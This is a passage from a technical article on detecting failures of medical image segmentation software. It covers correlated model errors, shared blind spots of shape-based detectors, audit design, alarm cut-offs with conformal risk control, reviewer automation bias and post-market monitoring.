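With four models, the effective size is 4 if ρ = 0 and 1 if ρ = 1. For polyps, ρ was about 0.52, which gives 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.52) = 1.56. Adding more models helps little, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even a hundred models have an effective size below 2. The effective size describes only variance, so it doesn't give the chance that all the models fail on the same scan.

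Choi and colleagues counted the worst third of Dice scores as failures, a much higher rate than a hospital would tolerate. Counting the worst quarter instead gave much the same average failure correlation between different networks, from 0.11 to 0.53 depending on the task. They did not measure failure correlations at rates as low as 5%, so the calculation above for rare failures uses an assumed correlation.

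Choosing models with different names is not enough to avoid the problem. In a larger set of 17 networks, pairs from the same family but with different weights had correlations of 0.40 to 0.75, and pairs from different families still had 0.19 to 0.65. A further experiment imitated a careful buyer who picks the best network from each of four families on one half of the data and tests them on the other half. Over 200 random splits per task, the effective size was below 2 in every split for polyps, the heart, brain tumours and skin lesions, and in about half of the splits for the optic cup.

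Better training can make models more alike. Retraining the whole networks on the optic cup, instead of only the output layer, raised the correlation between different networks from 0.31 to between 0.58 and 0.66 and lowered the effective size from 2.42 to between 1.65 and 1.75. A likely reason is that better training removes the mistakes particular to each model and leaves those on images that are hard for all of them. On polyps, retraining left the effective size about the same. Hospital software is usually fully trained for its task, so the retrained networks probably represent it better.

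Five nnU-Net copies, each trained on a different part of the data, had an effective size of only 1.26 on the optic cup and 1.24 on three-dimensional heart scans because they tended to fail on the same scans. Pairwise Dice could still succeed in the benchmark because it depends on whether the copies make the same errors on those scans. Five copies can all fail on a prostate scan but produce different masks, and the low Dice between those masks flags the scan.

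Choi and colleagues measured this overlap on every task except brain tumours, but left out the nnU-Net copies. They marked the pixels that each model got wrong and computed the Dice score between these error regions. The score averaged 0.84 to 0.86 for pairs of models that shared weights or a release, and 0.40 to 0.50 for other pairs. Different networks therefore often do poorly on the same image but make errors in partly different places. These averages cover all test images, including those with good masks whose only errors are along the edge, so the overlap on serious failures could be higher or lower.

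In one comparison, they ran TotalSegmentator and two copies of a similar program, MRSegmentator, on 60 abdominal CT and 60 MRI scans. A hospital could install either program. Each scan's score was its average Dice over up to 13 organs. The correlation between the scores of the two MRSegmentator copies was 0.988 on CT and 0.975 on MRI. Between MRSegmentator and TotalSegmentator, it was 0.976 on CT and 0.918 on MRI. The three models together had an effective size of 1.07 on CT and 1.27 on MRI, so by this measure the two extra models added almost nothing on CT.

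Some of MRSegmentator's training labels were made with TotalSegmentator's help, and both programs build on nnU-Net. These links may explain part of the dependence, but difficult scans could also produce it, and Choi and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. Averaging scores over the organs also hides differences between the programs. If one misses the pancreas and the other misses the duodenum, both can get the same low score on that scan, although comparing their masks would reveal the problem.

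All of these models segment images, whereas a shape score works from different information, so its misses may not follow the same pattern. No published study seems to have counted how many of a segmentation system's failures a shape score misses. In the closest study, Joham and colleagues fitted their shape score to the same masks, from one hospital, that they had used to train the primary system. The score still ranked failures at other hospitals much better than chance, so sharing labels and a hospital with the primary system did not prevent it from detecting failures. But the ranking result averages over all cases, so it doesn't show which bad masks received normal scores or whether those cases had anything in common.

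### How a shape score can share a blind spot

Until someone counts the cases that both the primary system and the shape score miss, the best guide to the overlap is what the two have in common. Both may depend on the same training labels, reference hospital, preprocessing or earlier pipeline steps. Pretrained weights and image artefacts, which cause problems for other detectors, affect a shape score much less.

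Errors in shared training labels can make the detector and the primary system miss the same cases. If the people who drew the training masks always stopped short of the tail of the pancreas, the segmentation network learns to leave it out. A shape score fitted to those masks learns that a pancreas without a tail is normal, so it raises no alarm. An audit that uses reference masks from the same people would also miss the error, because it would count the short mask as correct. Random label mistakes do less harm. They widen the range of shapes that count as normal and make the score less sensitive, but they don't bias both programs toward the same error.

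Free programs often share training labels. *In search of truth* (Giebeler, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2025) compared six anatomy models on chest CT scans. Five were trained on the TotalSegmentator CT dataset, one of them (CADS) after its developers had refined the labels. The developers of the sixth, MOOSE, used their own collection. Giebeler and colleagues had no reference masks, so they compared each model's mask with the region on which all six agreed and inspected the structures where agreement was below 90%. This is a sensible way to find the errors of individual models, but an error that all six make in the same way would not lower agreement and so would not prompt an inspection. A shape score avoids this source of shared error only if its reference masks come from people who worked independently of the training labels.

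**Reference hospital.** A shape score doesn't use brightness values, so a new scanner affects it only through the masks. New kinds of patient are a bigger concern. For example, a small reference set may not include a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined, usually at their lower ends. As with a kidney tumour, the score may then reject a correct mask and pass a wrong one. A wrong mask could pass if the network has learned only ordinary kidneys and leaves out the bridge between the two, because the mask would then show a pair of kidneys with a normal shape.

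Horseshoe kidneys are a realistic test case. *VIBESegmentator* (2024) reports that two programs for body MRI scans made errors on them. The team ran both programs on 1,000 scans and inspected 40 on which the programs agreed unusually poorly about at least one structure. One program had a serious fault in 12 of these scans and the other in 35, so both were faulty in at least 7. Because the team chose scans on which the programs disagreed, the sample would have missed any scan on which both made the same mistake.

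**Pretrained weights.** A detector may miss the same cases as the primary system if both build on related pretrained networks. This could affect detectors that use a ready-made image network, such as the DINOv3 score. It can't affect a score based on volume, length and similar measurements, which uses no network, or a VAE trained from scratch on masks.

Whether one network was derived from another is a poor predictor of the size of this effect. RAD-DINO, a network for chest X-rays, started from the weights of DINOv2. In tests by Choi and colleagues, DINOv2's scores correlated with RAD-DINO's more than any other network's did on the optic cup, but not on the optic disc or polyps. Networks trained on medical images were not much more independent than the others. Their average correlation with the original 11 networks ranged from 0.06 below to 0.05 above the usual level between different networks.

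The primary system and the detector often share a preprocessing step, and a shape score catches only some of that step's errors. If the file gives the wrong distance between slices, the organ comes out too long or too flat, which a score measured in millimetres should detect. Swapping left and right doesn't change the shape. If the scan cuts off half of an organ, the mask will usually look abnormal, but a reader would still have to work out whether the segmentation or the scan caused it.

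Cropping can also lead to a normal-looking mask in the wrong place. *MedSAM2-Anatomy* (2026) describes this for paired structures in scans of muscles and bones. If the scan contains only the left structure, the program's first pass may return a sliver for the right. A later step starts from that sliver, finds no structure to follow and drifts onto the left side. The final mask could have the shape of a healthy bone but carry the wrong label. The developers prevent this by skipping a structure if its first mask has less than 15% of the volume of its partner's mask. This rule can't help if the user asks for only one side or if the partner's mask is empty.

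Image artefacts from movement, metal implants or uneven brightness can mislead both the primary system and any detector that also reads the scan. A shape score is less vulnerable because an artefact can affect it only by changing the mask. The score has a good chance of catching a hole or spur in the mask, but it is more likely to miss the error when a brightness gradient makes the mask slightly too thin all round.

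In *Large-Scale Deployment and Analytical Implications of Structured Quality Control*, Kim, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied failures in earlier processing steps in diffusion MRI, which measures the movement of water to trace bundles of nerve fibres in the brain. The final results depend on a chain of programs that correct distortions, fit a model to each voxel and align the brain to an atlas. Trained raters visually checked the outputs of seven processing pipelines for 18,328 scans and recorded whether each output passed and whether all the steps before it had passed.

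In every pipeline that depended on earlier steps, a "non-trivial proportion" of the outputs passed although an earlier step had failed. In one case, the traced fibre bundle looked complete and had a normal course, but the program had traced it from an unreliable scan because the distortion correction had used a faulty synthetic image. In another, a table of connections between brain regions looked reasonable, although problems had been reported during preprocessing in the middle of the brain in most of the image volumes. Only one rater checked each output, so some of these passes may be oversights, but the examples suggest that many were not.

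Preprocessing failures are easier to notice in the output of some later programs than others, depending on how each program uses the scan. TractSeg, which traces fibre bundles, uses the preprocessed scan in several steps, so a bad scan often leads to thin or empty bundles. BRAID estimates brain age from two maps derived from the scan, and some preprocessing failures do not show in these maps.

A shape score can also miss errors from earlier processing steps, because it receives only the final mask. If skull stripping removes part of the brain and the network draws a plausible hippocampus in what is left, the score won't flag the error. The remedy is to check each step and pass the result on. A person should review any scan with failed skull stripping, whatever the shape score of its hippocampus.

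### Auditing the missed failures

An audit of shared blind spots needs the same data and the same fixed version of the primary system as the performance test, but it keeps the individual failures instead of averaging over them:

1. Choose the definition of failure and the alarm setting before looking at the results.
2. Get reference masks from experts who drew neither the training labels nor the detector's reference set.
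3. Run both programs and count the failures with and without an alarm, and the good masks with and without one. A missing structure counts as a missed failure unless another check flags it.
4. Break the counts down by site, scanner, disease and patient group.
5. Look at every missed failure and note which of the routes above could explain it.

The following counts are invented. They come from 2,000 scans with 100 failures.

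| Group | Scans | Failures | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier surgery, scanner A | 1,200 | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| No earlier surgery, scanner B | 600 | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Earlier surgery, either scanner | 200 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| All | 2,000 | 100 | 74 | 26 |

Recall is 20% among patients with earlier surgery and 88% among those without, although the overall figure of 74% looks acceptable. Scans of patients with earlier surgery make up a tenth of the total but more than half of the missed failures. Recall hardly differs between the two scanners.

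With only 20 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the recall in operated patients runs from about 6% to 44%. Even the upper end is far below 88%, so the blind spot is real. Smaller differences take more data to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a group with 30% missed failures from one with 10%, an audit needs about 60 failures in each group, or 1,200 scans with reference masks per group at a failure rate of 5%. Even if the detector catches all of 30 failures, it could still be missing almost 10% of such cases.

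If the checking program also segments, the number of scans on which both programs fail gives an early warning that they share failures. In 2,000 scans, if each program failed on 5%, we would expect about 5 joint failures if the failures were independent and about 52 if their correlation were 0.5, a difference that an audit of this size can easily detect. Choi and colleagues recommend reporting joint-failure rates and correlations alongside the effective size, which they calculate only if each model has at least five failures and five passes. A precise estimate needs many more than this minimum.

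Images from one patient tend to fail together, so they are not independent evidence. On the brain tumour task, which had 3,365 slices from 146 patients, Choi and colleagues estimated how much more strongly pairs of models were correlated if they shared weights or a release than if they did not. The 95% interval for this difference was 0.327 to 0.353 when they resampled individual slices, and more than three times as wide, 0.296 to 0.388, when they resampled whole patients. Auditors who compare 30 groups will probably find one that looks bad by chance, so they should confirm a suspected blind spot on new patients.

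Rare groups will never supply 60 natural failures. For these, the audit can use deliberate test cases:

| Route | Test case | Sign of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Ordinary scans that independent experts outline again | The new outlines differ from the predicted masks in a consistent way, without alarms |
| Reference hospital | Patients with rare anatomy, such as horseshoe kidneys or removed organs | The mask has a normal shape that the patient doesn't have |
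| Pretrained weights | The same scans with a detector built on an unrelated network | The new detector flags failures that the old one missed |
| Preprocessing and cropping | Scans with left and right swapped, wrong slice spacing or one end cut off | The mask is wrong and the score stays normal |
| Image artefact | Scans with added movement or a brightness gradient | The mask shrinks or shifts without an alarm |
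| Earlier step | Scans on which skull stripping or alignment has failed | The final mask passes |

The primary system should segment each altered scan, and only the cases on which it fails should count towards recall, because an artefact does not always cause a failure. In the VIBESegmentator study, four of the 40 inspected scans had swapped water and fat signals, but one of the two programs made only small mistakes at the borders of the affected areas. Results from altered scans show whether a blind spot exists, but not how often it will affect patients.

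A further test is to give the detector a good and a bad mask of the same scan. Some detectors learn which scans are difficult and give those scans low scores even when the mask is good. In *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026), an AI agent trained its own program to predict the Dice score and used it to decide how to revise its masks. The predictions had a rank correlation with the true scores of 0.66 to 0.88 across different scans, but 0.25 across masks of the same scan. The agent repaired 11 of 38 failed masks with this program, 10 without it, and 36 when it received the true scores.

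The list of missed failures also helps in choosing another detector to run alongside the shape score. Suppose, in the invented example, that pairwise Dice flags 78 of the 100 failures, including 6 of the 26 that the shape score missed. A method that compares the mask with the image flags only 60, but these include 18 of the 26. Pairwise Dice is better on its own, but combining it with the shape score catches only 80 failures, while combining the image-based method with the shape score catches 92.

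## Setting the alarm threshold and handling flagged cases

The hospital has to decide which detector scores set off an alarm. AURC doesn't help with this choice because it averages over all possible cut-offs. Flagging more cases catches more failures but also sends more good results to reviewers. A sensible cut-off therefore depends on how common failures are, how much harm a missed one could cause and how much time the reviewers have.

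### Three ways to choose the cut-off

The simplest rule is to review a fixed number of scans. If a radiologist has time to check 50 of the 1,000 scans in a week, the 50 most suspicious ones go to review. This requires no reference masks and makes the workload predictable, but nobody knows what share of the failures it catches. The number reviewed also stays the same when something goes wrong. If a scanner fault causes 100 bad masks in one week, at least 50 of them go unreviewed. A hospital can avoid this by flagging every scan above a fixed score, such as the score that 5% of last year's scans exceeded. The number of alarms then rises when the scores get worse.

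A hospital can instead aim for a target recall. It collects failures from its own primary system and sets the cut-off so that the detector flags, say, 90% of them. The workload is then whatever results from that cut-off. A cut-off tuned on a few failures usually does worse on new ones, but there is a simple correction. If the cut-off misses m of n failures, the expected share of missed failures among new cases from the same population is at most

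$$\frac{m+1}{n+1}.$$

To keep this at or below 10%, a hospital with 19 failures can choose a cut-off that misses one of them (2/20), while a hospital with 9 failures has to choose a cut-off that catches them all (1/10).

Another option is to limit the error that nobody sees, such as the share of all cases that contain an unflagged failure or the share of wrong pixels outside the area that a reviewer checks. The hospital chooses the limit, and a statistical procedure finds a cut-off that meets it.

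### Limiting the error left unseen

*Conformal risk control* is a procedure of this kind. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* applies it to skin photographs and breast ultrasound images. The reviewer gets the mask with the suspicious areas highlighted, and the procedure determines how much to highlight:

1. Train a network to estimate, for each pixel, the probability that the mask is wrong there.
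2. Highlight every pixel whose probability is above a cut-off.
3. Take n calibration images with reference masks. For each one, compute the loss L, which is the share of its wrong pixels that are not highlighted.
4. Use the highest cut-off that satisfies the condition

$$\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_n + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where α is the target, here 20%. The added 1 stands for a new image with the worst possible loss, on which the reviewer would miss every error. It makes the rule stricter when there are few calibration images. With 99 images, the losses may average 19.2%, but with 9 images they may average only 11.1%.

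This procedure guarantees that a reviewer who checks all the highlighted pixels will miss at most 20% of the wrong ones on average. The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new images are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same population and their order carries no information. The average is taken over both the choice of calibration images and the new image, so a particular hospital's average miss rate can exceed 20%. When the researchers redivided the skin images at random 500 times, the loss for errors far from the outline averaged 19.4% but exceeded 20% in 41% of the divisions.

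Most wrong pixels lie along the outline of the mask, where a reviewer would look anyway. A single cut-off can therefore meet the target by highlighting the outline, even if it fails to highlight, for example, part of a tumour that the mask left out. On the skin images, a single cut-off missed 31.8% of the errors more than five pixels from the outline. Using one cut-off for the band along the outline and another for the rest of the image reduced this to 19.3%, while the highlighted area grew from 9.8% to 11.4% of the image. On ultrasound, the share of these errors missed fell from 36.4% to 20.9%, but the reviewer had to check 20.0% of the image instead of 15.1%.

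The procedure can meet the target even when the error map is poor. With a much simpler network, it still met the target on the skin images, but it had to highlight 17.8% of each image. The size of the highlighted area is therefore a better measure of the network's quality than the guarantee.

A hospital that accepts or rejects whole cases needs a limit on silent failures per case, not per pixel. Tommasino and Rinaldi (2026) set such a limit in *SCOUT* for a program that finds tissue on digitized microscope slides. They grouped related slides, by patient where possible, and counted a group as a silent failure if it contained a bad mask that raised no alarm. They started with a cut-off that flags every slide and relaxed it step by step as long as the calibration groups gave 95% confidence that the silent failure rate would stay below the target. With 128 calibration groups and a target of 10%,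 this rule tolerates silent failures in at most 6 of the groups, or about 5%.

Of the 113 test groups, 21 had at least one bad mask. The 10% target led to alarms on 31% of the slides. Silent failures remained in 11 groups, compared with an average of 16 when the same share of slides was chosen at random. A 5% target left only 3 silent failures but required review of 71% of the slides.

The limit applies to silent failures as a share of all cases, including those sent for review. If 600 of 1,000 cases go to review and 40 of the other 400 are failures, silent failures make up 4% of all cases but 10% of the results that nobody checks. A limit above the system's failure rate is useless. If only 2% of cases fail, the system meets a 10% limit even with the alarm switched off. A useful limit for such a system might be 0.5%, and it takes about 600 calibration cases without a single silent failure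 to be 95% confident of meeting it.

### When the scans change

Both guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. When the skin study applied its cut-offs unchanged to an outside collection of 200 images, the share of distant errors missed rose to 26.2%. The researchers then recalibrated on a random half of these images and tested on the other half, repeating this with different splits. The average miss rate returned to 19.3%, and the highlighted area increased from 13.9% to 16.2% of the image. Recalibration can catch errors to which the network assigns a low probability only by highlighting much more of the image.

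The effect can be larger between CT collections. Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, used a similar guarantee to adjust the masks themselves. For each of 12 organs, they set a probability cut-off for including a voxel in the mask, so that the mask would miss at most 10% of the organ on average. This worked on scans from the original collection. On 163 scans from another collection, the masks of 7 organs missed more than 10% on average, and the average for the duodenum rose from 6% to 30%. The two adrenal glands met the target only because their cut-off was zero, which marks the entire scan as adrenal gland.

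The second collection included many patients who had lost all or part of an organ to surgery, but this made little difference. The average share missed was 11.1% in cancer patients without such surgery and 12.2% in those whose organ had been completely removed. A hospital's old cut-offs may therefore be unsafe even if its patients have ordinary anatomy.

For six of the organs, including the liver and kidneys, 25 local scans were enough to set a useful new cut-off with 90% confidence. Conformal risk control needed only 10 to 15 scans because it controls the average risk over all possible calibration sets, without giving that confidence for the particular set used. When Adhikary and colleagues gave both methods 25 scans, conformal risk control left up to 17.4% of individual cases with more than 10% of the organ missing, compared with at most 1.0% for the stricter method.

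These numbers are small because every scan helps to set the cut-off for a mask. Only failures help to set an alarm threshold for a target recall, and at a failure rate of 2%, finding 19 failures takes about 950 scans with reference masks.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues built an entropy alarm from the averaged voxel probabilities of three hippocampus programs (InnerEye, FastSurfer and HippoSeg). For each of three patient groups, they chose the cut-off on 30% of the hippocampi and tested it on the rest. The alarm had a recall of 91.7% under the Dice rule, but its precision was only 44.2%, and it flagged up to 35% of cases. At that highest rate, 100 cases would produce about 35 alarms, of which about 15 would be failures and 20 would be false.

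About 17% of the masks failed in this test. To see what would happen elsewhere, one needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good masks that are flagged. Of 100 masks, about 83 were good and 19.5 of those set off the alarm, so the rate is about 23.5%. If p is the failure rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 masks, assuming that recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

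| Failure rate | Failures | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 170 | 156 | 195 | 44% |
| 5% | 50 | 46 | 223 | 17% |
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 230 | 7% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 233 | 4% |

In a clinic where 2% of masks fail, 1,000 masks would include 20 failures. A reviewer would check almost 250 flagged masks to find 18 of those failures, or about 14 masks for each failure caught. The alarm would still reduce the number of silent failures to about 2.

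Such low failure rates are realistic for some commercial software. In *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, Temple and Rowbottom (2024) ran a product on CT scans of 500 head and neck patients and compared its outlines of four organs with experts' outlines. They counted an outline as a gross failure if its Dice score was more than three standard deviations below the average of an earlier group. The failure rate was 1.2%, ranging from 0.4% for the brainstem to 2.2% for the lower jaw. Less severe errors were presumably more common.

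The assumption behind the table may not hold. A clinic with few failures probably has clearer scans, so its good masks may cause fewer false alarms, but its remaining failures may be harder to detect. The recall is also uncertain, since the test covered roughly 80 hippocampi and about 14 failures. With 13 of 14 caught, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 66% to nearly 100%.

The cut-off would also need to change. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues chose it to maximize the F1 score, which depends on the failure rate because it combines recall with precision. At a failure rate of 2%, the cut-off with the highest F1 score would normally raise fewer alarms. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 23.5% to about 1.9%. This detector may not be able to reach that rate without missing many more failures.

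The study counted the left and right hippocampus separately, but a radiologist usually opens the whole scan. If false alarms on the two sides were independent, about 41% of scans with two good masks would have at least one false alarm. The true figure should be lower because false alarms on the two sides are probably not independent.

### Excluding a scan and delaying a result

In research, a team can drop suspect cases. *Kidney segmentation in neck-to-knee body MRI of 40,000 UK Biobank participants* describes doing this with a dataset so large that a reviewer would need about 670 hours to check every mask, even at one minute each. The team first looked at a flattened overview of each scan and removed those with obvious faults. It then segmented the kidneys and applied two stages of automatic checks to the results for the 39,432 participants without reference masks.

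In the first stage, the team looked for scans on which even a perfect mask could give a wrong volume. Each scan consists of overlapping blocks, so the program checked whether the images and the masks matched where blocks overlap. It also checked whether the kidneys were so close to the top or bottom edge that part of them might be missing. The team flagged the worst 1% or 2% on each rating, about 3.6% of participants in total, then reinstated a few with small kidneys that had been flagged only for being near the edge.

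The second stage rated each mask on how smoothly the kidney's shape changed from slice to slice and on how many voxels lay outside the two largest pieces. The worst 1% on each rating added another 1.8% of participants to the flagged cases. Some of these masks included part of the spleen or liver.

This approach applies a review budget to several simple scores. In the end, the team excluded about 5%, or nearly 2,000 people, and estimated that up to a third of them might have had usable results. Without reference masks, the team could not tell how many failures remained among the other 37,468 people. But it inspected unusually large and small volumes and found plausible explanations, such as a missing kidney.

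Many of the excluded participants had abnormal kidneys, which can bias later research. Suppose 200 people in a hypothetical study of 10,000 have cystic or fused kidneys. If the checks exclude 60% of these 200 and 4% of everyone else, they remove 512 people, or about 5% of the sample. Only 80 of the remaining 9,488 people have abnormal kidneys, or 0.8% instead of 2%. A study of what causes these abnormalities would also lose most of its cases, probably including the most severe ones. Researchers should therefore compare the excluded people with the rest by age, sex and diagnosis. If the groups differ, correcting the masks of the excluded cases is better than dropping them.

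A hospital can't drop a patient whose scan is flagged, so a false alarm uses a reviewer's time and may delay the result. How much the delay matters depends on the task. A hippocampal volume can usually wait a day, but a radiologist should read a scan with a possible haemorrhage at once, whether or not the detector has finished. For urgent tasks, an alarm should move the case up the queue instead of holding back the result.

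### What happens after an alarm

The reviewer must know how to judge the result. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues tested whether staff noticed errors at several points of an automated radiotherapy process. At the step where staff uploaded and approved the organ outlines, they detected none of the errors. These staff were not trained to check outlines, and the team concluded that a radiation oncologist must review the outlines. A technician can still handle alarms with an obvious technical cause, such as an empty mask or a wrong orientation label.

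To check a segmentation, the reviewer needs the original scan with the mask drawn as an outline that can be switched off. It also helps to show the reason for the alarm, such as "volume below the first percentile" or "programs disagree in the front third". A map of suspicious areas saves time but shouldn't replace a look at the whole organ. In the skin and ultrasound study, the highlighted areas could miss 20% of the errors on average and still meet the target. In one image, the primary system had missed a small lesion entirely, and the map highlighted only part of it.

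It is harder to decide whether the reviewer should see the primary system's result at first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The product was simulated, so these figures show how strongly advice can influence a reader but not how often this happens in practice.

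The effect was smaller in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked at scans of the brain's blood vessels with and without AI markings. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with a false AI finding as unremarkable when they couldn't see the marking, and 23% when they could. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times, but with only 30 ratings in each experience group, a small effect on them could have gone unnoticed.

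A reviewer who sees the model's mask or label along with an alarm may still accept a wrong result. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable, and an alarm is the same kind of warning.

Readers don't always defer to AI, though. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when second readers followed a wrong first opinion, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI as if it came from a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen cut-off.

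Hiding a classifier's label from the radiologist adds little work. The radiologist reads the flagged scan, records a finding and only then sees the label. Hiding a mask takes much more work, because the reviewer would have to draw a new one. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* cites observations that physicians' outlines of pelvic organs vary less if they start from an AI outline, which suggests that physicians tend to follow it. A reasonable compromise is to have the reviewer mark the first and last slice of the organ, or measure its length, before seeing the mask. This should at least reveal whether the mask is missing large pieces of the organ.

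The next step depends on the cause of the failure. Running the same network again on the same scan usually returns the same mask, so a rerun is useful only if the input or the program has changed. If the skull-stripping step removed part of the brain or a label was wrong, staff can correct the error and repeat every later step. If the patient moved too much, a new scan may be the only solution. Masks of unusual anatomy usually need correction by hand. In the study by Temple and Rowbottom, unusual anatomy caused 15 of the 24 gross failures, for example when the software included a surgical metal plate in the jaw. Dental artefacts caused four others, the patient's position caused three, and two had no clear cause.

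A second program can sometimes correct a flagged result before a person reviews it. Tommasino and Rinaldi ran a large image network only on the half of each slide's candidate areas that their detector scored as most suspicious. This reduced the share of failed groups from 47.8% to 26.5%, the same as running it on all the areas, while running it on a random half didn't help. Requiring stronger evidence to add tissue than to keep it lowered the rate to 18.6%. The detector should score the corrected mask again, and a person should still check it if it is flagged again.

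### Too many alarms, or too few

A reviewer who checks 14 masks to find one failure may start approving them without looking closely. There seems to be little direct evidence on how people respond to frequent false alarms from segmentation detectors. Temple and Rowbottom are concerned that people who rarely encounter an error may miss it. That concern would also apply to checking every mask without a detector. They suggest varying the amount of review with the risk instead of inspecting everything by hand.

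A hospital can measure how often reviewers recognize flagged failures by adding a few known failures to the queue. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, planted errors in 5 of 20 automated radiotherapy plans and had five medical physicists review the plans as they would in everyday work. For segmentation, the planted cases should be real failures from earlier patients, kept separate from current records so that a wrong mask cannot enter anyone's treatment. If reviewers approve many of them, the detector's recall overstates how well patients are protected. A detector that flags 90% of failures and reviewers who recognize 80% of the flagged ones together catch only 72%.

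The absence of an alarm can also mislead doctors, who may look at a mask less carefully when they know a detector has checked it. It is therefore better to display "no alarm" than "verified", and to state which kinds of error the detector can't find.

### Keeping the detector up to date

Reviewing flagged cases reveals false alarms but not missed failures. The only systematic way to find missed failures is to check a random sample of the unflagged cases. If a hospital checks 300 and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged masks are wrong. In the clinic with a failure rate of 2%, up to 7 of the roughly 750 unflagged masks could still be wrong, so recall could be as low as about 70%. Lowering the upper limit from 1% to 0.2% takes about 1,500 checks without a failure, which most hospitals would have to spread over months or years.

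Sampling can be more efficient if the hospital checks more masks near the cut-off, where failures should be more common. Suppose it checks 1 in 10 masks just below the cut-off and 1 in 100 of the rest. A failure in the first group then counts as 10 missed failures and one in the second group as 100. The hospital shouldn't leave the second group out, because a shared blind spot produces bad masks with normal scores. Mixing the random checks into the ordinary queue, without telling reviewers which cases were flagged, prevents them from checking the unflagged ones less carefully.

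Corrections made during routine work can also help estimate the failure rate. Temple and Rowbottom recommend counting the major corrections in the first 500 uses of each newly outlined organ. At a failure rate of 1.2%, this would find about 6 failures and give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 2.6%. Someone should also check the corrections, because in their study the expert's outline was the poor one in 20 of the 44 cases that at first appeared to be gross failures.

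Corrected masks from flagged cases are also convenient for retraining the detector. Retraining only on these would leave out the failures the detector missed, so the training data should include cases checked at random.

A new scanner, a change in the scanning protocol or an update of the primary system can make the cut-off wrong. A sudden rise in the alarm rate is a useful early sign, but it doesn't show whether the masks have become worse or only look different to the detector. The alarm rate can also stay constant when something has changed. After a planned change, the hospital should review a larger share of cases until it has enough local results to set a new cut-off. If the detector uses a reference set, the hospital may also need to add new cases to it, after checking that their masks are correct.

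For every case, the hospital should store the versions of the primary system, the preprocessing and the detector, along with the reference set and cut-off in use at the time. It should also store the score, the reviewer's decision and the mask that went into the report. If someone later discovers that an update cut off the tip of the hippocampus, the hospital can use these records to find the affected patients. It can also use the stored scores to calculate how many alarms a different cut-off would have raised, without running the software again.

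### Regulatory duties

In the United States, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of AI software submit a plan for future changes along with the product. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. An authorized product can therefore change while a hospital is using it, which is another reason to record versions and ask the vendor for notice of updates.

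In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on how their devices perform after sale. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires organizations that use high-risk systems to monitor them, have trained people oversee them and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. The Act's duties start in stages, so a hospital should check which already apply to its software.

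Incident reports cover only errors that someone has noticed, so a silent failure may never be reported. None of these rules specifies how many unflagged results to check, so each hospital has to choose its own number.
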